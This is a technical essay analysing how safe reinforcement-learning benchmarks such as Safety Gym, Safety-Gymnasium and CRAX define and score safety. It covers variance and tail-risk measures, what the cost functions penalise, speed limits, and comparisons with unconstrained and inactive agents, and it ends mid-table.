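Measures of variability did not separate safe policies from unsafe ones on this grid. Every policy had the same worst outcome, so minimax could not rank them. Variance did not help either, because an agent that fails nearly every time has very steady returns. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible.

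### The feed tank

Their larger experiment used a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The column works best with an outflow of 0.8 from the tank, so the reward at each of 16 steps was

$$r=-(F-0.8)^2,$$

where $F$ is the outflow the agent chose, between 0.55 and 1.05. Liquid entered at a random rate. The tank level started at 0.4 and changed at each step by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. A level outside the range from 0.25 to 0.75 was an error state, but the reward did not depend on the level.

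An agent that always sets the outflow to 0.8 ignores the tank limits, yet its return is 0 in every episode. This is the best possible return, and it has zero variance. The mean inflows at the first four steps are 1.8, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.5, which raise the level from 0.4 to 0.74 if the outflow stays at 0.8. Given the random variation that Geibel and Wysotzki specified, the level after four steps would exceed the limit of 0.75 in roughly 30 per cent of episodes.

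They gave the task to a learning algorithm by Neuneier and Mihatsch that has a risk parameter, $\kappa$. Values near −1 make it favour policies with good best cases, and values near 1 make it favour those with good worst cases. The algorithm found the policy that always chooses 0.8. The result was not sensitive to $\kappa$ because that policy's return does not vary (its best and worst returns are both 0).

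Geibel and Wysotzki's own method, which directly controls the probability of an error state, could learn to keep the tank level within its limits in almost every test run, but it had to give up some return to do so. The squared deviations from the ideal outflow added up to about 0.008 per episode when they allowed a 20 per cent risk, and to 0.02 when they allowed only 10 per cent.

A defender of variability-based methods could fairly object that the reward left out the hazard, so the outcome was certain from the start. The experiment is best read as a demonstration that substitutes a plausible industrial task for policy A. We can't infer from it how the same algorithm would have performed if the reward had penalized overflowing the tank.

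### When variance does track a hazard

Suppose now that the reward does include a penalty. The agent crashes at most once per episode, with probability $p$, and a crash costs $K$ points. If the rest of the return, $G$, varies independently of the crashes, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}[G]-Kp,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}(G)+K^2p(1-p).$$

With a penalty of 100 points, the crashes have these effects:

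| Probability of a crash | Average points lost | Variance added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 900 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The added variance rises with the crash rate until the agent crashes in half its episodes, then falls to zero for an agent that always crashes. When crashes are rare, the added variance is close to $K^2p$, so variance is a reasonable guide to which of two competent agents crashes less. Among agents that crash in more than half their episodes, the relation reverses. An agent that improves from crashing in every episode to crashing in half of them becomes much more variable, so someone who read low variance as safety would conclude that training had made it more dangerous.

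The mean does not have this problem, because the average loss grows steadily with $p$. Policy A has $p = 1$. A penalty of 5 lowers its return to 5, below B's, but the variances remain 0 for A and 4 for B.

Even when crashes are rare, their effect on variance is noticeable only if the rest of the return, $G$, is fairly steady. If $G$ has a standard deviation of 50, a crash rate of 1 per cent adds only 99 to its variance of 2,500. This raises the standard deviation of the whole return to about 51, a change an experimenter could easily miss.

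The formula also depends on the assumption that crashes and other earnings are independent. If they are not, the variance contains a further term:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}(G)+K^2p(1-p)-2K\operatorname{Cov}(G,X),$$

where $X$ is 1 in an episode with a crash and 0 otherwise. A crash that ends the episode early also cuts the other earnings. The covariance is then negative and the crashes show up more strongly in the variance. A dangerous short cut has the opposite effect. Take a robot that enters a hazard on half its trips, loses 4 points each time and gains 4 points from the time it saves. Its return is the same on every trip, so the variance is zero although the reward does include a penalty.

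### The same mean cost with different distributions

Giving hazards their own cost signal removes these complications, but the usual score is an average, which did not separate the steady and erratic agents discussed earlier. Suppose one agent has a cost of 20 in every episode, and another has a cost of 400 in 5 per cent of episodes and zero in the rest. Both average 20 and pass a threshold of 25. Over the worst tenth of episodes, the first agent averages 20 and the second averages 200, because half of the second agent's episodes in that tenth have a cost of 400 and the rest have a cost of zero.

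Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, call an agent tail-safe if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is within the threshold. Only the constant agent meets this standard. They point out that the usual Lagrangian method treats the two agents alike, because its weight on cost responds only to the mean. They also measured such tails in trained agents.

A chance constraint favours the bursty agent, as it did the erratic one. Value at risk (VaR), the smallest cost that no more than a given fraction of episodes exceed, can also favour it. For a fraction of one tenth, VaR is 20 for the constant agent and 0 for the bursty one, because only 5 per cent of the bursty agent's episodes have any cost. For a fraction of one hundredth, VaR is 20 for the constant agent and 400 for the bursty one. So even two measures of the tail can rank the agents' safety differently,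 and the VaR ranking depends on the fraction the researcher picks.

The right measure depends on how harm builds up. If a single unsafe step can injure someone, the constant agent is worse because it takes that risk in every episode. If harm comes from long exposure, as with an overheating motor, the bursty agent is worse. Mean cost counts 400 unsafe steps in one episode the same as 20 in each of 20 episodes, an assumption about adding up costs that Ray and colleagues made explicit.

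The bursty agent is also hard to detect. In a test of ten episodes, there is a 60 per cent chance of no bad episodes, which would give a measured mean cost of 0. A single bad episode would raise the mean to at least 40. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 episodes per trained agent, which is far better, but there would still be about a 23 per cent chance of seven or more bad episodes. That would put the measured mean above the threshold of 25, so the same agent could pass or fail by luck.

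### What a mean and a variance guarantee

Markov's inequality says how bad things can get when only the mean cost is known. For a cost that is never negative and any level $a$ above zero,

$$\Pr(C\ge a)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}.$$

A mean episode cost of 25 therefore allows up to 10 per cent of episodes to reach a cost of 250. If episodes last 1,000 steps and each step has a cost of at most 1, it allows up to 2.5 per cent of episodes to be unsafe at every step. For example, an agent with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of forty and zero in the others has a mean cost of 25.

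The best policy under the constraint can still produce such extremes. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a two-step problem with a budget $B$. The first step has a cost of $B/(2\delta)$ with probability $\delta$, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can earn a large reward at a further cost of $B$. The first step uses half the budget on average, so the best policy under the expected-cost limit takes the reward half the time. With a budget of 25 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the cost is at least 1,250 in one episode out of a hundred, and in half of those episodes the agent adds another 25. The overrun grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero.

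The large cost in this problem comes from bad luck rather than carelessness, so the example counts against the constraint more than the agent. Limiting the probability of an overrun would not solve the problem because, as McMahan and Zhu note, such a limit gives the agent no reason to avoid further cost once an episode is over budget.

Readers who know the variance of the cost as well as its mean can often say more. Tangri and Calliess build their training method on Cantelli's inequality. For a mean cost $\mu$, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and any $\ell>0$,

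$$\Pr(C\ge\mu+\ell)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\ell^2}.$$

If the mean cost and its standard deviation are both 25, a cost of 250 is 225 above the mean. The probability of a cost at least that high is then at most $625/(625+50{,}625)$, or about 1.2 per cent, compared with Markov's bound of 10 per cent.

Markov's inequality sometimes gives a tighter bound than Cantelli's. The bursty agent's cost has a variance of $400^2\times0.05\times0.95=7{,}600$. For the probability of a cost of 250 or more, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 12.6 per cent and Markov's gives 8 per cent, while the true probability is 5 per cent. Tangri and Calliess cite a proof that no bound using only the mean and variance can improve on Cantelli's for quantities that may take any value. Markov's inequality can do better here because it uses the fact that costs cannot be negative. For the probability of reaching a cost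 $a$ greater than the mean $\mu$, Cantelli's bound is tighter when $\sigma^2<\mu(a-\mu)$. With a mean of 25 and a level of 250, the standard deviation must be below 75.

The $\sigma$ in Cantelli's inequality is the standard deviation of cost across single episodes. The plus-or-minus figures in results tables often measure something else, such as the uncertainty of an average over training runs, and using one of them as $\sigma$ would give a falsely reassuring bound. Assuming that costs follow a normal distribution is also risky. In two of Tangri and Calliess's environments, that assumption understated the probability of exceeding the limit by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million.

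### Variance of cost and variance of return

Cantelli's inequality is applied here to the variance of cost, whereas some researchers have proposed defining safety by the variance of return. The two can differ completely. If the reward has no penalty for hazards, the bursty agent can have the same return in every episode while its cost jumps between 0 and 400. Policy B is the opposite case, since its cost is always 0 but its return varies.

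A low variance of cost indicates safety only if the mean cost is also low. An agent with a cost of 400 in every episode has a cost variance of zero, as does policy A. Together, the mean and variance of cost limit how often an agent can have a very high-cost episode. The mean and variance of return limit how often it can have a very low return, but this limit is relevant to hazards only if hazards lower the return.

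In Geibel and Wysotzki's setting, the total cost is always 0 or 1, so its variance, $\rho(1-\rho)$, follows from its mean, $\rho$, and adds no information. The variance becomes informative when an agent can keep accumulating cost within an episode, as in Safety Gym.

### From possible cases to actual benchmarks

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that low variance guarantees few hazards, or that a mean cost under the threshold guarantees that no episode is terrible, but it doesn't show how often the scores disagree in practice. Over policies A, B and C, variance of return and hazard entry have a correlation of −.50, so the steadier policies tend to be the ones that enter the hazard. Adding a policy D, which crosses the hazard in every episode and earns 14 or −6 with equal probability, changes the correlation to +.56.

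In a constructed example, the choice of policies determines the correlation. In a real benchmark, the correlation depends on which policies training tends to produce, whether the hazards lie on the quickest route to the goal, and whether entering a hazard lowers the reward.

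## What the benchmarks penalise

How closely a cost score tracks hazards, steadiness or task performance depends first on what the designers put into the cost function. The same cost of 1 can mean that a robot drove into a danger zone, pressed the wrong button or put a foot on the floor. Five questions help to sort these costs:

- Which event adds to the cost?
- Do the designers describe a harm, such as a collision or a broken object? A phrase like "safe region" doesn't count as a description.
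- Does a bad violation cost more than a slight one?
- Does the violation end the episode?
- Who or what sets the boundary between a free step and a costly one? (This boundary, such as a speed limit, is separate from the cost threshold, which limits the total over an episode.)

The table below applies these questions to three benchmarks that share a format. Safety Gym is the oldest. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adopted its robots and tasks and added others, including running with a speed limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt some of these tasks to run much faster on graphics processors and added four more, called Pathway, Height, Reach and Lift.

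The sorting is an interpretation of the published cost functions, and the designers might disagree with it. In the last column, "hazard" means that the designers name something that could go wrong apart from the task. The other labels cover costs that penalise a mistake in the task, limit how well the agent may do it, or restrict how it may do it.

| Source of cost | Event that adds to the cost | Harm described? | Does severity count? | Does it end the episode? | What sets the boundary? | Reading |
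| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Gym, hazards | Robot is inside a circle | Yes, a dangerous area | No | No | Designers | Hazard |
| Safety Gym, vases | Robot touches or moves a vase | Yes, a fragile object | No | No | Contact | Hazard |
| Safety Gym, pillars and moving objects | Robot touches one | Yes, a collision | No | No | Contact | Hazard |
| Safety Gym, wrong buttons | Robot presses a button that is not the target | No | No | No | The current target | Task error |
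| Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX, Circle | Robot leaves the permitted area | No | No | No | Designers | Restriction |
| Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX, Velocity | Robot exceeds a speed limit | Only in general terms | No | No | Speed of an unconstrained agent | Cap on performance |
| CRAX, Goal and Push | Robot hits an obstacle or enters a danger zone | Yes, a collision or dangerous area | Yes, in round zones | No | Designers | Hazard |
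| CRAX, Pathway | Foot enters a danger zone, or robot falls | Yes, a bad step or a fall | Yes | Only a fall does | Designers | Hazard |
| CRAX, Height | Body rises above a limit | Yes, a low ceiling | Yes | No | Difficulty level | Hazard |
| CRAX, Reach | Robot arm overlaps a danger zone | Yes, a dangerous area | Only the number of zones | No | Designers | Hazard |
| CRAX, Lift | A restricted foot touches the floor | No | Only the number of feet | No | Difficulty level | Restriction |

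Seven of the eleven kinds of cost in the table are hazards on this reading. This count doesn't show how often researchers use each task or how much each kind adds to a typical score.

### Equal weights in Safety Gym

In Safety Gym, hazards are circles on the ground that a robot can drive through, vases are small blocks that represent fragile things, and pillars are fixed obstacles. Gremlins are fast-moving objects that the robot has to avoid. Buttons are the targets in one of the three tasks.

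The simulator reports a separate cost for each kind of object, but Ray and colleagues based their scores on the combined 0-or-1 cost. Touching a vase for one step therefore counts the same as spending one step in a hazard circle. A robot that leans against a single vase for 20 steps has a cost of 20, twice that of a robot that brushes against ten different vases for one step each. A robot already inside a hazard circle can also hit a vase without increasing its cost for that step.

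Nobody knows how a violation involving a vase compares in severity with entering an unspecified danger zone, so any weights would be arbitrary. Equal weights are easier to remember than others, but the simplest response is to report each kind of violation separately. The simulator already outputs these numbers, so this would take researchers very little work.

The list of penalised events also changes between difficulty levels. In the easier of the two constrained versions of the Goal task, the robot can hit the single vase without penalty. In the harder version, hitting a vase carries a penalty of 1. The pillar in the Push task is likewise penalised only in the harder version. An agent that learns to ignore vases receives no penalty for hitting them in the easier Goal task, but the same behaviour is unsafe in the harder one. An average over all 18 environments combines scores from both versions.

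Wrong buttons are the hardest of the five kinds to call hazards. In Safety Gym, a button is wrong because it isn't the current target, whereas a wrong button in a factory might start a machine with someone's hand in it. The simulator picks a new target each time the robot presses the right button, and Ray and colleagues describe wrong buttons as incorrect goals. A robot that steers badly among the buttons will tend to get both a lower return and a higher cost, so the cost partly measures skill at the task.

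Safety Gym also ignores the severity of a collision, assigning the same cost to brushing a pillar as to hitting it at full speed. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) shows that a cost function can capture this difference. In its robot-navigation task, the cost of a collision depends on the robot's speed at impact, and the threshold represents the total impact energy the designer will tolerate, so the robot may touch a wall but not ram it.

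### Severity and falls in CRAX

Several CRAX tasks do count severity. In Pathway, a two-legged robot walks along a path with danger zones on it. For one foot and one zone, the cost of a step is proportional to

$$\Big(\max\big(0,\;1-\tfrac{d}{r}\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $d$ here is the distance from the foot to the centre of the zone and $r$ is the zone's radius. With a weight of 1, a foot at the very centre costs 1, a foot halfway out costs 0.25, and a foot at nine tenths of the radius costs 0.01. A hundred grazing steps cost as much as one step in the middle.

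A cost that rises towards the centre of a zone is a reasonable model of a hot surface that is hottest in the middle, but a poor model of a hole, where crossing the edge is enough to fall in. It also changes what the total means. In Safety Gym, a cost of 25 means 25 unsafe steps, while in Pathway it could mean 25 steps at the centre of a zone or 100 steps halfway in. In CRAX's Goal task, the cost rises with depth in round zones but is the same anywhere inside a square one.

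In CRAX, as in most simulations of walking robots, the episode ends if the robot falls, meaning that its torso leaves a normal range of heights. Pathway is the only task in which the fall itself adds to the cost. In the other tasks, a fall adds no cost and prevents any further cost by ending the episode.

Suppose a humanoid robot has a speed limit and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above it. If it sprints for 20 steps and then falls, its cost for the episode is 20, which is under the usual threshold of 25. If it runs at the same speed for 2,000 steps without falling, its cost is 2,000, which is a safety score 100 times worse. The return is much lower in the episode with the fall, because the robot can't earn any reward afterwards, so the accident shows up as poor task performance.

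Tomilin and colleagues were following a convention of the physics simulator here, and a fall in an empty simulated world needn't hurt anyone. But most people watching a real humanoid would probably call the fall the safety problem. For a reader interested in falls, episode length matters as well as cost.

### Where the speed limits come from

Chow and colleagues limited the speed of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for "stability and safety". The following year, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, set speed limits for six simulated robots. Each limit was half the speed that an unconstrained agent reached after a million steps of training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. They also tried a quarter and three quarters of that speed, to see whether their method could meet different limits.

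In this version, the cost of each step was the robot's speed. Speed added up over equal time steps is proportional to the distance covered, although the match here is only approximate because training gave later steps less weight. The constraint was therefore close to a cap on how far the robot could go, and covering distance is most of what a walking robot is meant to do. The reward also has other parts, so methods with similar costs can have very different returns. On the humanoid, two methods with costs of about 19 had average returns of 471 and 4,530.

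Safety-Gymnasium kept the speed limit at half the unconstrained speed but changed the cost. According to its documentation page *Safe Velocity*, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot is above the limit and 0 if it isn't. (One passage in the paper by Ji and colleagues still describes the cost as the speed itself, but the paper's appendix agrees with the documentation.) A robot can no longer make up for speeding by going slowly afterwards, but exceeding the limit by 1 per cent now incurs the same cost as going at twice the limit.

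The documentation gives two sets of limits, one for each version of the tasks. CRAX's easiest level uses the limits from version 1, rounded, and its hardest level halves them. All speeds are in metres per second.

| Robot | Safety-Gymnasium, version 0 | Safety-Gymnasium, version 1 | CRAX, hardest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 1.31 |
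| Humanoid | 2.35 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 1.71 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.88 | 3.21 | 1.60 |
| Swimmer | 0.05 | 0.23 | not included |

From version 0 to version 1, the hopper's speed limit doubled, the swimmer's rose to nearly five times its old value, and the humanoid's fell by 40 per cent. As a result, a hopper moving at 0.5 metres per second went from unsafe to safe, and a humanoid moving at 2 metres per second went from safe to unsafe. The documentation gives no physical reason for the changes, and its rule doesn't require one, because the limit depends on how fast PPO made the robot run. A better training algorithm would raise the limit even if the robot's body stayed the same.

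The rule has a good practical justification, because a relative limit makes the constraint matter for every robot, as a test of constrained algorithms requires. If the version 1 limits are half of what unconstrained agents reached, the hopper's top speed was about 1.5 metres per second and HalfCheetah's about 6.4. A common limit of 2 metres per second would then never affect the hopper, but it would cut HalfCheetah's speed by more than two thirds.

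The rule can't identify a speed at which something bad happens. The version 1 limit for the humanoid is about human walking pace. That might be too fast near a toddler and needlessly slow in an empty warehouse, but the simulated robot runs in an open space with nothing to hit.

The reward in these tasks rises with speed, and the cost begins at a certain speed. A low cost can therefore mean either that the agent learned to respect the limit or that it never learned to run fast enough to break it. The second case is an example of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness, and it follows directly from how the cost is defined.

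Limiting speed can still be sensible, because faster robots hit harder. The navigation task of Chow and colleagues counts speed for this reason, but only when the robot collides with something. The Velocity tasks would test hazard avoidance only if designers added something for the robot to damage, or set the speed limit from data on how fast real robots are moving when they fall over or injure people.

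### Restrictions without a stated harm

In CRAX's Lift task, a six-legged robot called Spider has to walk forward while keeping certain feet off the floor. The cost at each step is proportional to the number of restricted feet touching the floor. The easiest level restricts two feet, the next three, and the hardest four, which leaves only the middle pair to walk on. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the task forces unusual gaits, but they don't mention any harm from putting a restricted foot down.

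Neither the reward nor the cost depends on why the robot's use of some legs is restricted. Those legs might be damaged and unable to bear weight, or they might be carrying something, but the task would be just as coherent if the designers called the cost signal "style". If the robot covers a good distance at low cost, this shows only that it learned a difficult walk. If it covers no distance, a low cost shows even less, since a robot that topples over early stops adding to its cost.

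Ji and colleagues set similar limits in their tasks for robotic hands, in which one hand throws a ball and the other catches it. Two of the tasks restrict the joints of a forefinger. One joint normally turns from −20 to 20 degrees, and the safety task adds a cost of 1 whenever it goes outside −10 to 10. Two other joints normally turn from 0 to 90 degrees, and their permitted range is 22.5 to 67.5. Each permitted range is exactly the middle half of the natural one. As with the speed limits, these ranges are based on what the robot can do, not on the angle at which the finger breaks. Real joints do wear out faster near their limits, so this restriction is easier to defend than the one on Spider's feet, but a designer concerned about wear would be unlikely to choose exactly half for every joint.

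Circle belongs in the same group. The agent earns reward by moving quickly around a circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a permitted strip narrower than the circle. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 units to either side of the centre for one robot and 2.5 for another, so the boundary cuts across the rewarded path. In Safety-Gymnasium, coloured walls mark the boundary, but the paper doesn't say what lies beyond them. If it were a cliff, Circle would be a hazard-avoidance task with the same cost function.

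Ji and colleagues built camera-based tasks on a simulated construction site, where the robot has to avoid fuel drums and exhaust fans. A fuel drum is a more convincing hazard than a plain cylinder and is harder to recognise in a camera image. But unless the cost function also changes, the score contains no more information about how bad the collision was, which limits what anyone can conclude from an object's label.

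### Benchmarks with other kinds of cost

AI Safety Gridworlds is a set of small grid puzzles that DeepMind released in 2017. Ray and colleagues explain that the agent observes a reward function for its objective, while a hidden performance function measures whether it achieves the objective safely. Only one of the puzzles is specifically about safe exploration.

In a CMDP benchmark, the training algorithm receives the cost, so a low cost score shows that an agent can learn a rule from many examples of breaking it. A good score on a hidden function is evidence that the agent behaves well without that signal, which is closer to what people want from a robot that meets a hazard nobody listed. However, a single performance number can mix safety with success, as a return with penalties does.

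SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on John Conway's Game of Life, measures how much an agent disturbs patterns that its task gave it no reason to touch. These side effects need not be dangerous, so a SafeLife score is a better measure of the side effects that concern Krakovna than of hazard avoidance.

Other benchmarks vary the setting:

- MetaDrive is a driving simulator in which crashes and leaving the road add to the cost, and both are easy to recognise as hazards.
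- The DSRL suite supplies recorded data from MetaDrive, Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, a further set of simulated robot tasks, so that agents can learn without acting. Its costs therefore mean whatever they meant in the original benchmarks, including the speed limits.
- GUARD offers a wider choice of robots, tasks and constraints in much the same style as Safety Gym.
- HASARD uses a first-person shooter game, in which the agent has to learn from images.
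- Safe-control-gym comes from control engineering and lets researchers put constraints on a robot's state and on the commands it receives.
- SafeOR-Gym (2025) takes its problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling.

SafeOR-Gym uses the word "safe" most loosely. Constraints in operations research typically concern capacity, stock and demand. Breaking one may make a plan impossible to carry out, or just more expensive, without putting anyone in danger. Exceeding a capacity limit could damage equipment in a power grid, but in a warehouse it might only mean renting more storage space. Averaging scores over such problems would combine violations with very different consequences.

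### The reply that costs are stand-ins

Designers could answer complaints about Spider's feet or HalfCheetah's speed by saying that the costs are abstract stand-ins, meant to test whether an algorithm can pursue one objective while keeping a second signal within a limit. For that purpose, it doesn't matter what the second signal represents.

Ray and colleagues describe their environments as "inspired by (though not exact simulations of)" practical safety issues in robotics. Tomilin and colleagues say that the threshold is adjustable and that tightening it makes a task harder.

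The difficulty levels in CRAX make good sense if the speed limit is only a way of making the problem harder, and very little sense otherwise. A humanoid moving at 1 metre per second is within the limit on the first two levels and over it on the third, though the robot is the same and just as likely to hurt someone on all three.

The reply works, but it supports only a narrow claim. On Kane's account, the designer has to say what the score is for. Under this reply, it is for measuring constraint satisfaction, which means that the method achieved a certain return while the average of a designated signal stayed under a certain limit. Lift is a good test of that. The reply doesn't support the further claim that the agents avoid hazards, because it allows the signal to represent something other than a hazard. A researcher can't use it to defend the speed limit and then report the result as evidence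 that a method makes robots safer.

Ray and colleagues wrote that the cost rate corresponds directly to safety outcomes. This is a claim about hazards, and it is fairly plausible for danger zones and collisions. Ji and colleagues present the speed limits as safety constraints, but warn that their results may not carry over to complex real applications and that they have not covered every form of constraint, such as those that arise when people and machines work together.

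Good scores on these benchmarks support even the narrow claim only for constraints with quick and plentiful feedback. Nearly every cost in the table arrives in the same step as the event that causes it, and the agent can usually carry on and try again. This suits algorithms that learn from frequent violations. Ray and colleagues noted that standard methods without a memory of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. An algorithm could learn well this way and still be useless when the first violation destroys the robot, or when the damage appears an hour after the action that caused it.

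### Return variance is missing from the scores

Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX don't score the variance of the return. Ray and colleagues had rejected it as a definition of safety, and none of Safety Gym's three metrics measures it. For Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues publish average rewards and costs. Their software library also logs the variance of cost during training, but this measures the spread of violations, which can be high or low regardless of the return.

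Tomilin and colleagues average the reward and cost of each trained agent over 128 episodes. They also measure how early in training a method reaches a good return and how far it exceeds the cost threshold along the way. Their error bars measure differences between training runs, so they don't show how consistent each agent is from episode to episode. Suppose ten runs each produce an agent whose return is 0 in half of its episodes and 100 in the other half. Every agent averages about 50, so the error bars are small even though each agent's return swings between 0 and 100.

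Low variability appears instead as a goal of particular algorithms, such as Gehring and Precup's, which favours predictable states, and in tests of robustness. For example, Ji and colleagues mention that safe-control-gym lets researchers disturb a robot's commands, state and inertial properties, such as its mass. These tests measure how steadily a controller performs when conditions change. That is useful, but it differs from low return variance, which means that returns vary little between episodes under one policy in one environment.

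Someone with access to the episode records could compute the return variance for these benchmarks without any new training. Interpreting it would take more care. Safety Gym rearranges the scene at the start of every episode, so some episodes put the goals close together and others put them behind a row of hazards. If $R$ is the return and $L$ is the layout, the variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid L)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid L]\big).$$

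The first term is how much the agent's results vary when it repeats the same layout. The second comes from differences in how hard the layouts are for that agent. A capable agent may have a large second term because it reaches many more goals on easy layouts than on hard ones. To separate the terms, a researcher would have to run each agent several times on each of a fixed set of layouts.

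## Comparisons with unconstrained and inactive agents

A robot that never moves will usually have a low cost, and so will one that has learned too little to get near a hazard. A low cost is therefore good evidence of hazard avoidance only if agents like these would score differently. Campbell and Fiske called this discriminant evidence, and here it means showing that the cost score doesn't merely track task performance.

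A skilful agent might have a low cost because it steers well and hits few obstacles, but a poor or idle agent might also hit few because it hardly goes anywhere. Researchers need one comparison to rule out skill and another to rule out inactivity.

### What unconstrained agents rule out

Ray and colleagues trained some agents on reward alone to check that their Safety Gym environments were not "trivially" safe. They used PPO and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Both learned the tasks well but incurred high costs, so skill at these tasks doesn't produce a low cost by itself. Unconstrained agents also had higher costs in the harder environments, which contain more unsafe objects, as expected if the score measures contact with hazards.

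CRAX does less well on this check. It has eight tasks with three difficulty levels each, and in three of these 24 settings unconstrained PPO finished under the cost threshold of 25. Tomilin and colleagues point out that the threshold makes no difference in two of the three, the easiest levels of Height and Pathway. The third is the middle level of Pathway, where PPO's cost was 21.8. All seven constrained methods also met the threshold in these three settings, but this doesn't show how well they handle constraints.

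The easiest level of Height also shows that a constrained method can lose reward for reasons unrelated to safety. PPO earned 5,230 there, and its Lagrangian version, PPO-Lagrangian, earned 2,793. No method exceeded the threshold at any point in training, so the need to meet it can't explain the gap.

Unconstrained agents are no help with inactivity. A parked robot would also have a much lower cost than PPO.

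### Return and cost rise together in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues compared PPO and TRPO with three constrained methods: a Lagrangian version of each, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which adds a cost limit to every TRPO update. The table gives each method's averages over all 18 constrained environments, with three training runs per environment. PPO's results define a score of 1.

| Algorithm | Final return | Cost rate over training | Final cost above the threshold |
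| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

Return and cost rate rank the five algorithms in the same order and have a correlation of .99, so the cost rates could be predicted almost perfectly from the returns alone.

Ray and colleagues concluded that reward and cost "trade off against each other meaningfully". A real trade-off would make reward and cost fall together, since a robot that goes around the hazards between it and its goals has time to reach fewer goals. But inactivity would also make both fall, since a robot that moves less reaches fewer goals and fewer hazards.

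The comparison also includes only five algorithms. Two rankings of five unrelated algorithms would match by chance once in 120 times, but these five represent only three approaches, two of which appear twice. Two rankings of three approaches would match by chance one time in six. Within the pairs, the order depends on differences in cost rate of only 0.004 and 0.02.

Return and cost rate also cover different periods, because return describes the finished agent and cost rate includes all of training. The last column also describes the finished agent, and it reverses the order of the two Lagrangian methods.

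### Comparison with a part-time agent

For comparison with these numbers, suppose the PPO agent runs as usual for a quarter of every episode and sits still, clear of any hazard, for the rest. Its return and cost would both fall to about a quarter of their usual values. Whatever fraction of the time it runs, its normalised cost roughly equals its normalised return, although it has learned nothing about hazards. A constrained method should therefore have a ratio of normalised cost to normalised return below 1.

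PPO-Lagrangian's ratio over the 18 environments is 0.245/0.24, or 1.02. On these averages, it did no better than PPO would if it were kept still three quarters of the time. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the cost rate includes early training, when even a method that eventually learns to avoid obstacles still hits them. The average also hides large differences between Safety Gym's three robots: Point, which slides and turns; Car, which has wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs.

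| Cost rate divided by return | Point | Car | Doggo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| CPO | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.48 | 0.65 | 5.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.80 | 0.64 | No return |

Every constrained method beats the part-time agent on Point and Car, so inactivity can't fully explain their lower costs there, but none beats it on Doggo.

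An agent can also get a ratio below 1 by being better at the task. Unconstrained TRPO gets 0.67 on Point because it earned 44 per cent more return than PPO at nearly the same cost rate. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are more fairly compared with TRPO, the algorithm they extend, and their ratios are still lower than TRPO's on Point and Car. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of comparison standard in its benchmark by building all its constrained methods on TRPO, with the same network size and training procedure, and including plain TRPO as the unconstrained baseline. This makes a difference in scores easier to attribute to the safety component.

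On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 0.0 and an excess cost of only 0.021. The Safety Gym ranking rule puts agents that meet the cost threshold, or very nearly do, above all others, so PPO-Lagrangian ranks above an unconstrained agent that walks to its goals. Unconstrained PPO learned to control Doggo well, and Lagrangian methods earned reasonable returns in several Point environments, so the failure came from combining Doggo's body with the constraint. The cost penalty plausibly discourages movement before the robot has learned to walk well enough to earn any return.

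These robots may not have been motionless. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate on Doggo was still about a fifth of PPO's, and a robot can have a return of zero if it wanders without getting closer to the goal. Poor performance doesn't guarantee a low cost either. Unconstrained TRPO's return on Doggo was 0.688, lower than PPO's, but its final excess cost was 50% higher.

### Safe results with little reward in CRAX

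Tomilin and colleagues called an agent safe if its average cost was below 25, and counted the safe agent with the highest reward in each setting as the winner. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96 per cent of settings but won only two, while P3O was safe in 71 per cent and won eight. Unconstrained PPO also won two, both in settings where its average cost was below 25 without any constraint.

The last column below counts safe results in which the method earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward in the same setting. The cutoff is arbitrary, but an agent below it has done very little of its task.

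| Method | How it handles cost | Safe settings, out of 24 | Wins | Safe, with under a tenth of PPO's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a weight on cost | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Limits expected cost in each policy update | 20 | 6 | 9 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the weight with a feedback controller | 19 | 1 | 1 |
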